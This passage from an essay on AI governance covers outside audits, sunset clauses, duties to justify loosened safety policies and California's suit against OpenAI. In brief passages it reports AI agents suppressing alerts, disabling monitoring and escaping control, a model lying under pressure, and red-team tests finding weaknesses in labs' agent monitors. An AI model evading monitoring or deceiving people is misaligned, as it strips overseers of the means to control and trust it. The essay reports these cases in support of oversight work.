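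Anthropic later gave METR much wider access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

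Anthropic invited METR but did not pay it. Scripps News reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. METR therefore has no fee to lose, but it still depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes an assessment can decline further ones.

Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR got 1.9 times because its access let it include models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall estimate was about double, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, and METR offered more than one explanation for the difference.

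Readers can't do much to settle that question, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Redactions were less of a problem in an exercise the previous spring, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they hid nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

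Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a real danger if the risk comes from speed itself. It is a reason to keep the details from rivals, but a regulator or a second auditor could still read them in confidence.

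The finding was not clearly bad news for Anthropic either, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would welcome faster progress. METR's criticism of the February report is better evidence that the company tolerates an unfavourable review.

In September Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from that commitment, but an example of why such evaluators are useful. Embedded evaluators can see decisions as the company makes them, without waiting for the next report, but they may also adopt the company's views. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

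An evaluator can guard against this by testing safeguards directly, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they took their own readings. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, done with Redwood Research, another safety group. METR said the testers again found new weaknesses.

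### Audits required by law

METR's work depends on invitations, but some American states have started to legislate for audits. Illinois will require them annually from 2028, and California adopted laws on AI auditors in September 2026. A draft of SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the act in 2025.

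A law that only requires developers to hire an auditor would recreate the market Gujarat had before the experiment. The Super Intelligence Force took roughly that approach at the federal level. A state could do better by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on all developers. It could also give the auditor a legal right to the evidence, so that a developer could not cut off access after a bad report. A second team could repeat some of the tests.

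The right to publish needs separate rules. In Gujarat the regulator received the audits and could punish a factory, so the public did not need to read them. Where no regulator can stop a model, publication is one of the few ways an audit can put pressure on a developer. A company that can delete evidence before publication has some control over that pressure. A law could let the auditor decide what is too sensitive to publish, or give an official the unredacted report.

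An annual timetable may also be too slow. Anthropic issued four versions of its RSP between February and May 2026, so an audit each January would miss the first three unless the auditor asked for them. As development speeds up, the same interval covers more change. At the pace METR estimated, a year between audits would cover about two years of progress at the earlier rate, and the longest gap between Risk Reports would cover about one year.

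### When the standard itself is weak

Even a well-paid, independent auditor who arrives on time usually checks whether a company meets its standard, not whether the standard is good enough. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking apparently lied under pressure almost half the time, yet an honest auditor could have confirmed that it was within the company's limit. The certificate would have been accurate but might have made the model sound honest.

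The problem is worse when the company can rewrite the standard. An auditor checking Anthropic against version 2.2 of the RSP could have reported a breach if the company lacked the required safeguards and neither paused nor invoked the competitor clause. The same conduct might pass under version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. If Illinois's auditors check each developer only against its current framework, a developer could improve its audit result by promising less.

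METR's assessment avoided part of this trap because it measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models and did not certify compliance. But that left Anthropic to decide whether it had crossed its own threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it had, based on her reading of the policy. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own view within weeks.

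Auditors could compare a developer's conduct with two versions of its framework, the current one and an earlier one from a fixed date. If a model passed the current version but failed the earlier one, the auditor would have to report both results. The developer could still argue that the change was a correction, but it could no longer use the audit to hide the change.

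## Sunset clauses and other time limits

Under a sunset clause, a rule, power or permission ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. By contrast, when the US Environmental Protection Agency missed its review dates for lead, the old limit stayed in force. A sunset clause therefore determines what happens when the people in charge can't agree or never get round to the question, and its effect depends on what expires.

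Suppose three bodies, such as two houses of a legislature and a president, must all agree to repeal or renew a safeguard, and each is independently 60 per cent likely to favour keeping it. If the safeguard stays in force until repealed, it ends only if all three oppose it, so it survives 94 per cent of the time. If it lapses unless renewed, all three must support it, so it survives only 22 per cent of the time.

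Sunset clauses resist the erosion of a standard only when they apply to exceptions to it. A waiver that lasts until someone revokes it will probably stay in place, while one that expires needs everyone's support again to continue. An expiry date on the safeguard itself lets the standard loosen without anyone having to propose or defend the change.

### Safeguards that lapse

In September 1994 the United States imposed a ten-year ban on new sales of many semi-automatic assault weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House of Representatives had backed the ban that May by only 216 votes to 214, so the expiry date may well have won the votes it needed to pass.

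By 2004 President Bush had said he would sign an extension of the federal assault weapons ban. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add one to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but the bill's supporters then turned against it and the Senate rejected it. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban lapsed on 13 September. In 2022 the House passed a new ban by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not take it up.

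The ban ended because the House took no action, not because Congress had weighed the evidence about its effects. A majority of senators had voted to keep it. There was still a respectable case for letting it expire. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, expected renewal to have at best a small effect on gun violence, partly because so many older magazines were still in circulation.

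*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a model that fits this outcome. In the model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, rather than on the temporary policy itself. House leaders could accept having no ban, so they had no reason to bargain.

On 9 April 2025, President Trump ordered expiry dates for a much wider set of rules. His order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, gave several agencies until 30 September to insert a "Conditional Sunset Date" into regulations issued under a list of energy laws. An agency must invite comments before a regulation expires, and may extend it only after finding that an extension is warranted.

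Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* describes what three of the agencies did. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) sunset rule took effect on 5 December 2025, except for one provision that the commission later rescinded after an objection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its rule that month and withdrew part of it. The Department of Energy did not act until May 2026, when it chose 21 parts of its rulebook to expire after a year, including a programme protecting contractors' employees and guidelines for choosing a nuclear waste site. It used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, received objections, and withdrew the rule on 9 July. An identical proposal remained pending. No court appears to have ruled on the order.

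The order's effect has been modest so far. FERC described the rules it chose as "outdated and unnecessary", according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Budgeting To Unleash American Energy”*, and set them to expire after a year. The Department of Energy chose 21 parts but left out the appliance efficiency standards, which the anti-backsliding rule protects, although the order also covers regulations under the appliance law.

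The larger danger is that rules expire by default. One commenter objected that the department's regulations would expire even if it never held the promised comment periods or announced a decision. An administration could loosen a standard simply by leaving its renewal unfinished or understaffing the office that handles renewals. All three agencies missed the order's deadline for adding expiry dates to their rules. If the lead limit had carried a five-year expiry date, the first missed review would have left the country with no limit.

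Supporters of sunsets reply that old laws cause trouble too. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker's argument that partisan gridlock leaves statutes outdated while agencies stretch them to fit new problems, and that expiry dates would give Congress a reason to update them. An AI law with a fixed computing threshold could become outdated in this way. But a legislature too gridlocked to update a statute may also be unable to renew it. McCarter & English's *New executive order seeks to sunset key energy regulations* adds that uncertainty about which rules will survive could discourage investment in energy infrastructure.

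### When renewal becomes routine

Unlike the assault weapons ban, most temporary laws do not lapse. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that statutes needing reauthorisation make up a significant part of Congress's work. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015.

Expiry dates are supposed to make legislators review how a law has worked, but Kysar (2011) argues that they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, finds that sunset reviews became less effective over time in American states, many of which passed laws in the 1970s that put their agencies up for periodic termination. The early reviews probably removed some agencies of little value. The remaining agencies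 then learned how to survive a review, and the process became routine.

Routine renewal of a safeguard is harmless, if wasteful, but routine renewal of a permission defeats the purpose of its time limit. In the shuttle programme, each waiver of the O-ring launch constraint covered only one flight, but the manager who wanted to fly issued six in a row.

A permission can still lapse when enough people oppose it. The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two, and a third added later, expired in March 2020 when the two houses and the president failed to agree on an extension. This restored the earlier limits on surveillance, whereas disagreement had ended the assault weapons ban.

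### Europe's exemptions for lead and mercury

The European Union has run one of the longest tests of permissions that expire. A 2003 directive, recast in 2011, restricts lead, mercury and now eight other substances or groups of substances in electrical equipment. Manufacturers can ask for an exemption for a specific use if no workable, reliable substitute exists or if switching would probably do more harm than good. An exemption lasts up to five years, or seven for equipment such as medical devices.

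Under the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*, a company must apply to renew an exemption at least 18 months before it expires. The exemption ends if nobody applies in time. Otherwise, it stays valid until the Commission decides, and a refusal is followed by a further transition period of 12 to 18 months.

The first of these defaults seems to work. According to *RoHS Annex III and Annex IV* (2021), by the consultancy NovaLoop, 90 exemptions were due to expire on 21 July 2021, and companies had submitted timely renewal requests for 55. On that count, companies let more than a third lapse, and no official had to prove that those exemptions were no longer needed.

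The second default favours the applicant. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2011/65/EU* (2023) put the average time for a decision at more than 24 months. Suppose a company applies 18 months before a five-year exemption expires, and the Commission takes 24 months to refuse and then allows the longest transition. The company keeps its exemption for seven years instead of five.

Some waits have been much longer. In January 2025 the Commission published draft renewals for several widely used lead exemptions. GreenSoft Technology's *EU RoHS Exemption Renewals Published* (2025) reports that these exemptions had had no effective expiry date since companies applied to renew them, in some cases as early as November 2019. The earliest requests had therefore been pending for more than five years, the longest a normal exemption can last. By December 2022 more than 60 requests were awaiting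 decisions, most of them for renewal.

Outright refusals seem to be uncommon. Amarir and Osterman's *Status of Lead Exemptions in the European Union's Directive* lists the recommendations that the Commission's consultants made on requests involving lead. In the four rounds that opened in 2012, which included requests for new exemptions, the consultants recommended granting 19 and refusing two, both for decorative lamps. Fortunato-Esbach's *Review of Nine Key RoHS Exemptions Recommends Significant Changes* describes a later review of nine existing exemptions, which proposed extending some by three or five years and phasing out others on a timetable.

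The directive's list of exemptions grew from one page in 2003 to six in 2011 and 18 in 2022. The page count overstates the loosening, because the directive came to cover more products, some listed exemptions had expired, and officials had split broad exemptions into narrower ones. Officials also tightened some exemptions, for example by lowering the amount of mercury permitted in fluorescent lamps. But the volume of lead used for one purpose had not fallen in twenty years, and the Commission could not confirm that regularly having to justify their requests led companies to replace hazardous substances.

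Its evaluation helps to explain why. Some applicants repeated their arguments from years earlier and again asked for the same length of time to find a substitute. Fewer outsiders were taking part, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2023) warns that declining participation by competitors and campaign groups can leave the evidence one-sided. An applicant whose business depends on an exemption will defend it, but a competitor with a lead-free product may not bother to oppose it, and the workers who recycle old electronics rarely have anyone to represent them.

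### Moving the start date

A legislature can also relax a standard before it applies. Under the EU's AI Act, duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, were to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices, the law moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the timetable for the separate duties on general-purpose models.

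The main reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies use these standards to show that they comply, and without them could not be sure what an inspector would accept. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also mentions the need for guidelines and common specifications, which the Commission can write itself when standards bodies fail to deliver.

This is a better reason for delay than inconvenience, but it concerns how to comply and does not suggest that a biased hiring system does less harm than legislators had believed. Civil liberties groups objected to the wider package when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, arguing that it weakened protections for fundamental rights. The delay also favors companies that did not prepare over those that did. A legislature that has moved a deadline once, days before it fell due, gives companies reason to expect another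 delay.

For some products, the postponement gives companies 16 more months to market models that will stay exempt after the duties begin. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before then, it may keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not materially change.

The Commission first wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* reports that the final law used fixed dates instead. Fixed dates resist drift better because, under the first plan, anyone who delayed the standards would also delay the duties.

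A start date also has a useful default. If Parliament and the member states had not agreed on a delay by 2 August, the duties would have begun. Those who wanted the delay therefore needed a deal, and it included a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators also rejected a proposal to exempt companies from registering systems that they had judged not to be high-risk.

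### An expiry date for a frontier model

Firm proposals to put an expiry date on a frontier model's approval are hard to find. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed licences for large data centres and for applications built on licensed models, and either kind of licence could have an expiry date. The American government has come close to approving releases in practice. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request until officials agreed to a broad launch in July 2026.

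EU law offers two templates for time limits. Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate lasts at most four or five years, and the assessor can extend it only after a new assessment. The EU also grants some medicines a one-year conditional approval on incomplete evidence, and the company must carry out further studies and apply each year to renew it. Conditional approval suits frontier models better, since nobody knows all of a model's abilities when it is released.

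Suppose a regulator approves a model for six months. Two months before the end, the developer would submit a new safety case, the evidence-backed argument for a particular deployment that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes. To avoid the repeated arguments of the lead exemptions, the regulator could require evidence gathered since the last approval, such as:

- new capability tests using the best current software and methods
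- attacks on the safeguards that outsiders have discovered since release
- records of misuse and of failures in monitoring
- a comparison with the original standard, not just with the case that the regulator last accepted.

The approval would also have to state what happens if the regulator has not decided by the expiry date. If the permission continues, the developer gains from delay, as manufacturers did with lead. If it ends at once, customers suffer because the regulator was slow. As a compromise, the permission could narrow in stages. The developer would stop accepting new customers on the expiry date, turn off the most dangerous functions after 30 days, and withdraw the model after 90.

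A waiver of a safeguard could follow the same pattern on a shorter timetable. If a developer suspended one of its controls on access to model weights while moving to a new data centre, the waiver might last two weeks, after which work without the control would have to stop. Someone other than the manager responsible for the work should decide whether to renew it, and the board should decide on any second renewal.

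Anthropic's delay of its next training run is a simple example of why defaults matter. In January the company will decide whether it has met its higher standard. If the evidence is still unclear, starting training anyway would make the delay a safeguard with an expiry date, whereas waiting for good enough evidence would mean that the permission to train had lapsed.

Carpenter (2024) gives reasons to doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI if regulators copied it too simply. The product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. A developer can retrain a model or give it new tools, so an approval would need to end early after any significant change. An expiry date also can't work once a model's weights are public.

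### Customers who can't do without it

Even a regulator with good evidence may renew an approval because withdrawing the model would now do too much harm. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model is expected to do 6 units of harm a year and that keeping it off the market would do 4. A regulator that weighs the two refuses approval. But if it allows the model out for a year, and hospitals, banks and software firms build their systems around it, withdrawing it might then do 9 units of harm, so the same regulator renews the approval even though the model is no safer.

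This has happened with lead. According to the Commission's evaluation, even an 18-month transition would have caused considerable economic harm for some uses that no longer qualified for an exemption, because complex supply chains take longer to adapt. AI users can protest much sooner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because users complained, even though they already had the newer model.

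A regulator could limit the disruption when an approval expires by requiring the developer to keep an older approved model running as a fallback and to state the expiry date in customers' contracts. It could also make first terms short, so that the first renewal comes before many firms have built on the model.

Dependence on a particular AI model may be weaker than dependence on lead solder, since developers replace their models every few months and customers are used to switching. But if each approval lasts a year and each model lasts six months, no approval will ever come up for renewal. The regulator would need to attach the expiry date to the safeguards or waivers that successive models share, so that releasing a new model does not reset it.

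## Duties to justify a relaxation in public

A duty to justify requires an organisation to give its reasons whenever it loosens a standard. Unlike an expiry date, which makes the holder of a permission argue for it again, this duty applies even when nothing is about to expire.

The weakest version of this duty requires the organisation to publish the change. A stronger version requires it to publish its reasons too, and the strongest lets a court or regulator reject those reasons and undo the change. If NASA had had to publish its waivers, outsiders would have learned that it had set aside the same launch constraint six times. If it had also had to publish its reasons, they could have questioned the 5 per cent margin, but only someone with the power to reject those reasons could have stopped the flights.

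### Reasons that a court can reject

American federal agencies work under the strongest version of this duty. Before changing most regulations, an agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the significant ones. People harmed by the change can then sue, and a court will set aside a decision it finds arbitrary.

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit all new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts by the 1984 model year. It expected this to save about 12,000 lives a year. In October 1981, under a new president and with the car industry struggling, the department's safety agency rescinded the rule. The agency said carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and that people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. It said it could therefore no longer be confident that the rule would make more people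 wear belts.

The Supreme Court rejected this explanation in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring airbags, which it had not discussed at all. Five of them also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because a driver who does nothing stays protected by an automatic belt but not by an ordinary one. The court refused to consider reasons that the agency's lawyers supplied afterwards.

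The lawsuit saved the standard, but the department's new rule, issued in 1984, did not cover all new cars until September 1989, six years later than first planned.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the US Supreme Court clarified how fully an agency must explain a change of policy. The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on isolated swearwords in broadcasts. The justices held, by five votes to four, that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. It must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and believe the new policy is better. It must explain more fully if the change rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. These tests apply equally to tightening and loosening.

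Agencies often fail such tests. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University counted agency wins in fewer than a quarter of the lawsuits it tracked over policy changes in President Trump's first term, compared with roughly 70 per cent under earlier administrations. The institute generally favours regulation, and it counted cases where an agency gave up after being sued as losses. An agency that loses can also make the same decision again with a better explanation.

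Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP would probably do fairly well on the *Fox* test, because the company admitted the change and gave reasons that it evidently believed. *State Farm* would be harder to satisfy, because a court would want to know why Anthropic had dropped the pause instead of letting outsiders judge the thresholds. Anthropic's answer, that no well-established reviewers existed to do more, might be enough. But the company gave no reason for dropping radiological and nuclear risks, so that change would probably fail.

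*State Farm* also bars an agency from relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A law on AI frameworks could likewise exclude some reasons in advance. If it excluded a rival's behaviour, a developer would have to defend a relaxation with evidence about the danger or the safeguard.

### Reasons that investors can reject

The UK Corporate Governance Code uses the milder method of comply or explain, which lets a company depart from a standard if it publishes its reasons. British listed companies have worked under versions of it since the 1990s. Shareholders judge the explanations and can vote against directors if they are not satisfied.

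In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer also made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman, although the code says one person should not hold both jobs. The company explained the decision at length. More than a fifth of shareholders declined to back Rose that summer, and a year later about 38 per cent supported a motion to appoint an independent chairman by July 2010. Neither vote removed him, but the company appointed a separate chief executive, who started in 2010.

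Most departures get less scrutiny, and the explanations are often poor. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, studied 245 large companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies gave no explanation for about one departure in six and explained many others with stock phrases. A 2009 study for the European Commission found inadequate explanations for more than 60 per cent of departures across the EU.

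The method does sometimes allow sensible exceptions. In another study, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with specific, genuine reasons for departing from the code tended to outperform those that fully complied. A reader who insists on specific reasons may therefore be able to tell, at least roughly, whether a relaxation corrects a standard or erodes it.

Comply-or-explain rules work in corporate governance because shareholders may lose money when a company is poorly governed, so they have a reason to scrutinize its explanations. AI safety lacks such an audience. When a developer loosens a safeguard, the people at risk are mostly outsiders with no vote in the company, while its shareholders may gain from the earlier release.

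### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 makes developers publish reasons but gives nobody a clear power to reject them. The state took this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across American states, where the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

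The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside assessors and what prompts it to update the framework. The law does not set a capability threshold or require a particular safeguard.

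A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must keep the full text for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Only the attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

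SB 53 leaves developers a lot of discretion. It does not define a "material" change, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Anthropic, for example, called its footnote change of May 2025 minor. The developer can also give its reasons after the change takes effect. If SB 53 had governed the RSP, Anthropic could have put version 3.0 into force on 24 February 2026 and waited until 26 March to explain it.

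The act also sets no test for whether a justification is good. A developer breaks the law if it publishes nothing or makes a materially false statement about its risks or safeguards, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A true but weak reason appears to be enough, for example that competitors do not take the same precaution.

Developers sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice voluntarily, and those that do can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

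| Matter | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
| Explanation of changes | A justification for each material change | A dated record of how and why, for every update |
| Who receives the new version | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |
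| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Quality required | None beyond covering the ten matters | At least "state-of-the-art" |

The rule in the last row gives the EU's AI Office a basis for rejecting a weakened framework that California's attorney general lacks. The office could find that the new version no longer meets the state of the art and use its powers under the AI Act. But it does not approve updates in advance. And if every leading developer loosened the same safeguard, the state of the art might drop too. The public would also see less than it does in California.

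OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the two sets of rules. The company promises to assess the document at least every 12 months, present material updates to a board committee and publish its justifications within 30 days. It also promises that when it accepts a model's remaining risk, it will record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold.

Recording those conditions is useful. If Thiokol had written down that its case for flying held only while erosion stayed below the calculated maximum, the first deeper erosion would have invalidated that case, and managers would have needed a new one. But OpenAI promises only to document these conditions and makes no promise to publish them.

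### Two documents at each company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited the RSP as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. It wrote that developers would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". A reader could reasonably have expected the RSP's promises to become enforceable.

On 19 December, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI published its own compliance document the following May and kept the Preparedness Framework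 alongside it.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that Anthropic now has a vague legally binding document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside detailed promises that are not legally binding. She describes the framework as significantly thinner than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, Anthropic designed it to make an audit against it easy to pass.

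OpenAI's documents give some support to this charge. The OpenAI compliance document repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition for cyberattacks almost word for word, as "Tier 3", but omits the instruction to halt development. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but allows "continued development" where the risk is acceptable. The document also lacks the specific safeguard against misalignment that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the same dispute arose now, the Midas Project would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by breaking a promise.

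The companies explain the split as a way to go beyond the law. Anthropic wants the RSP to reflect its view of what best practice should be, even where that differs from current rules. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and the newer compliance document an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. It adds in the compliance document that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal computing-power thresholds.

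There is a sensible argument for keeping some commitments voluntary. If breaking any promise carries a penalty, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less, so a voluntary document may be the only place for ambitious commitments. But Anthropic's promise to pause was outside the law's reach, and the company still dropped it about two months after publishing the separate document.

Though weaker in other respects, the legal documents cover some risks that the companies' voluntary policies omit. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, which are not among the thresholds in version 3.0 of the RSP. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its compliance document includes harmful manipulation, a risk the EU Code requires developers to assess. The commitment is weak, since OpenAI calls its work on that risk "exploratory" and prefers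 to monitor for it after release. Still, it is harder for a company to drop a risk that the law lists.

SB 53 may also apply to some of the voluntary promises. It forbids materially false or misleading statements, in the compliance document or elsewhere, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it knew it was not, the attorney general could argue that the claim broke the law. No court appears to have considered this argument.

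The split probably made little difference for version 3.0. If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have required a justification within 30 days, and the company published a long one the day it released the new version. Legal force matters more when a developer breaks a promise that is still in its policy. The Midas Project's complaint is therefore strongest when it concerns enforcement, since the companies could still have rewritten their stronger promises if SB 53 had covered them.

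### What publicity changes

Anthropic wrote in its December 2025 announcement that SB 53 ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The relaxation in Version 3.0 was very public, and it stood. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

Publicity deters a relaxation only if the embarrassment would outweigh its benefit to the company. To use invented numbers, if criticism does a company 4 units of harm, the company will give up a change worth 2 but go ahead with one worth 10. If three competitors have already made the same changes, the criticism may do only 1 unit of harm, and the company will make both. Publicity is therefore more useful against minor conveniences than against the relaxations a company most wants. Anthropic's reputation seems to have survived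 the removal of its pause promise well enough, since the company still earned the highest grade in that summer's AI Safety Index.

A smaller case turned out differently. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a list of safety commitments it had made to the Biden White House. After the press reported this, Anthropic said it still held to the commitments and would add a section about them, which was an easy change for the company to make.

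Somebody has to notice a change before publicity can have an effect. The Midas Project's public tracker, Watchtower, records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Independent tracking matters because a company's own list of changes may be incomplete. Steven Adler pointed out that OpenAI's list for its 2025 policy revision did not mention that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

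Checking whether companies keep their promises is much harder than comparing texts. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what 16 companies had published about the eight commitments they made to the White House starting in 2023. The commitments were worded so loosely that the researchers had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judge each company on every one, making 480 judgements.

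The companies scored 52 per cent on average, from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These figures measure public evidence up to the end of 2024, so a company that protected its weights well but did not publish how could still score poorly. Most of the commitments did not require publication. The White House had set up no way to monitor them, so outsiders could not tell whether a low-scoring company had neglected its commitments or had kept them without publishing the evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest a public report after six months.

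Publication can also warn a regulator early. The EU's five-day rule gives the AI Office a chance to question a new framework before many models have been released under it. SB 53's 30-day deadline is less useful, because a developer could loosen its framework, release a model the same day and explain the change a month later. The developer would still have to summarise the model's risk assessments at release, which might reveal that something had changed.

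### The case against OpenAI

California has brought one major enforcement case, though apparently not over a revised framework. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about it.

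CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two grounds for the suit, public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts do not list SB 53 as a separate claim, and nobody seems to have won a penalty under it yet. The choice may reflect the remedies available under each law. SB 53 provides for penalties, while the attorney general is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

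California alleges that OpenAI's published assurances about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A promise with no penalty of its own can still have legal consequences if a court agrees that it misled people.

The complaint also uses OpenAI's disclosures about its failures. It cites an early October report in which the company revealed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI was also the source of the figure of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents. The company replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

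Those reports did not satisfy the state. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigators. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI was treating publication as a substitute for answering questions. An enforcer needs the underlying evidence and people who can interpret it. Bonta had announced a year earlier that he would hire such people, namely an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

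The lawsuit may also make other developers less candid. A company that explains exactly why it loosened a safeguard, including its doubts, gives future plaintiffs evidence, so its lawyers have reason to prefer the stock phrases common in British annual reports. American law addresses a similar problem in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from use in lawsuits for damages. A legislature could likewise keep a developer's stated reasons for a relaxation out of damages claims, while leaving the developer liable for what it did and letting regulators use the reasons to reject the change.

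## Commitments that depend on rivals, and rules that bind them all

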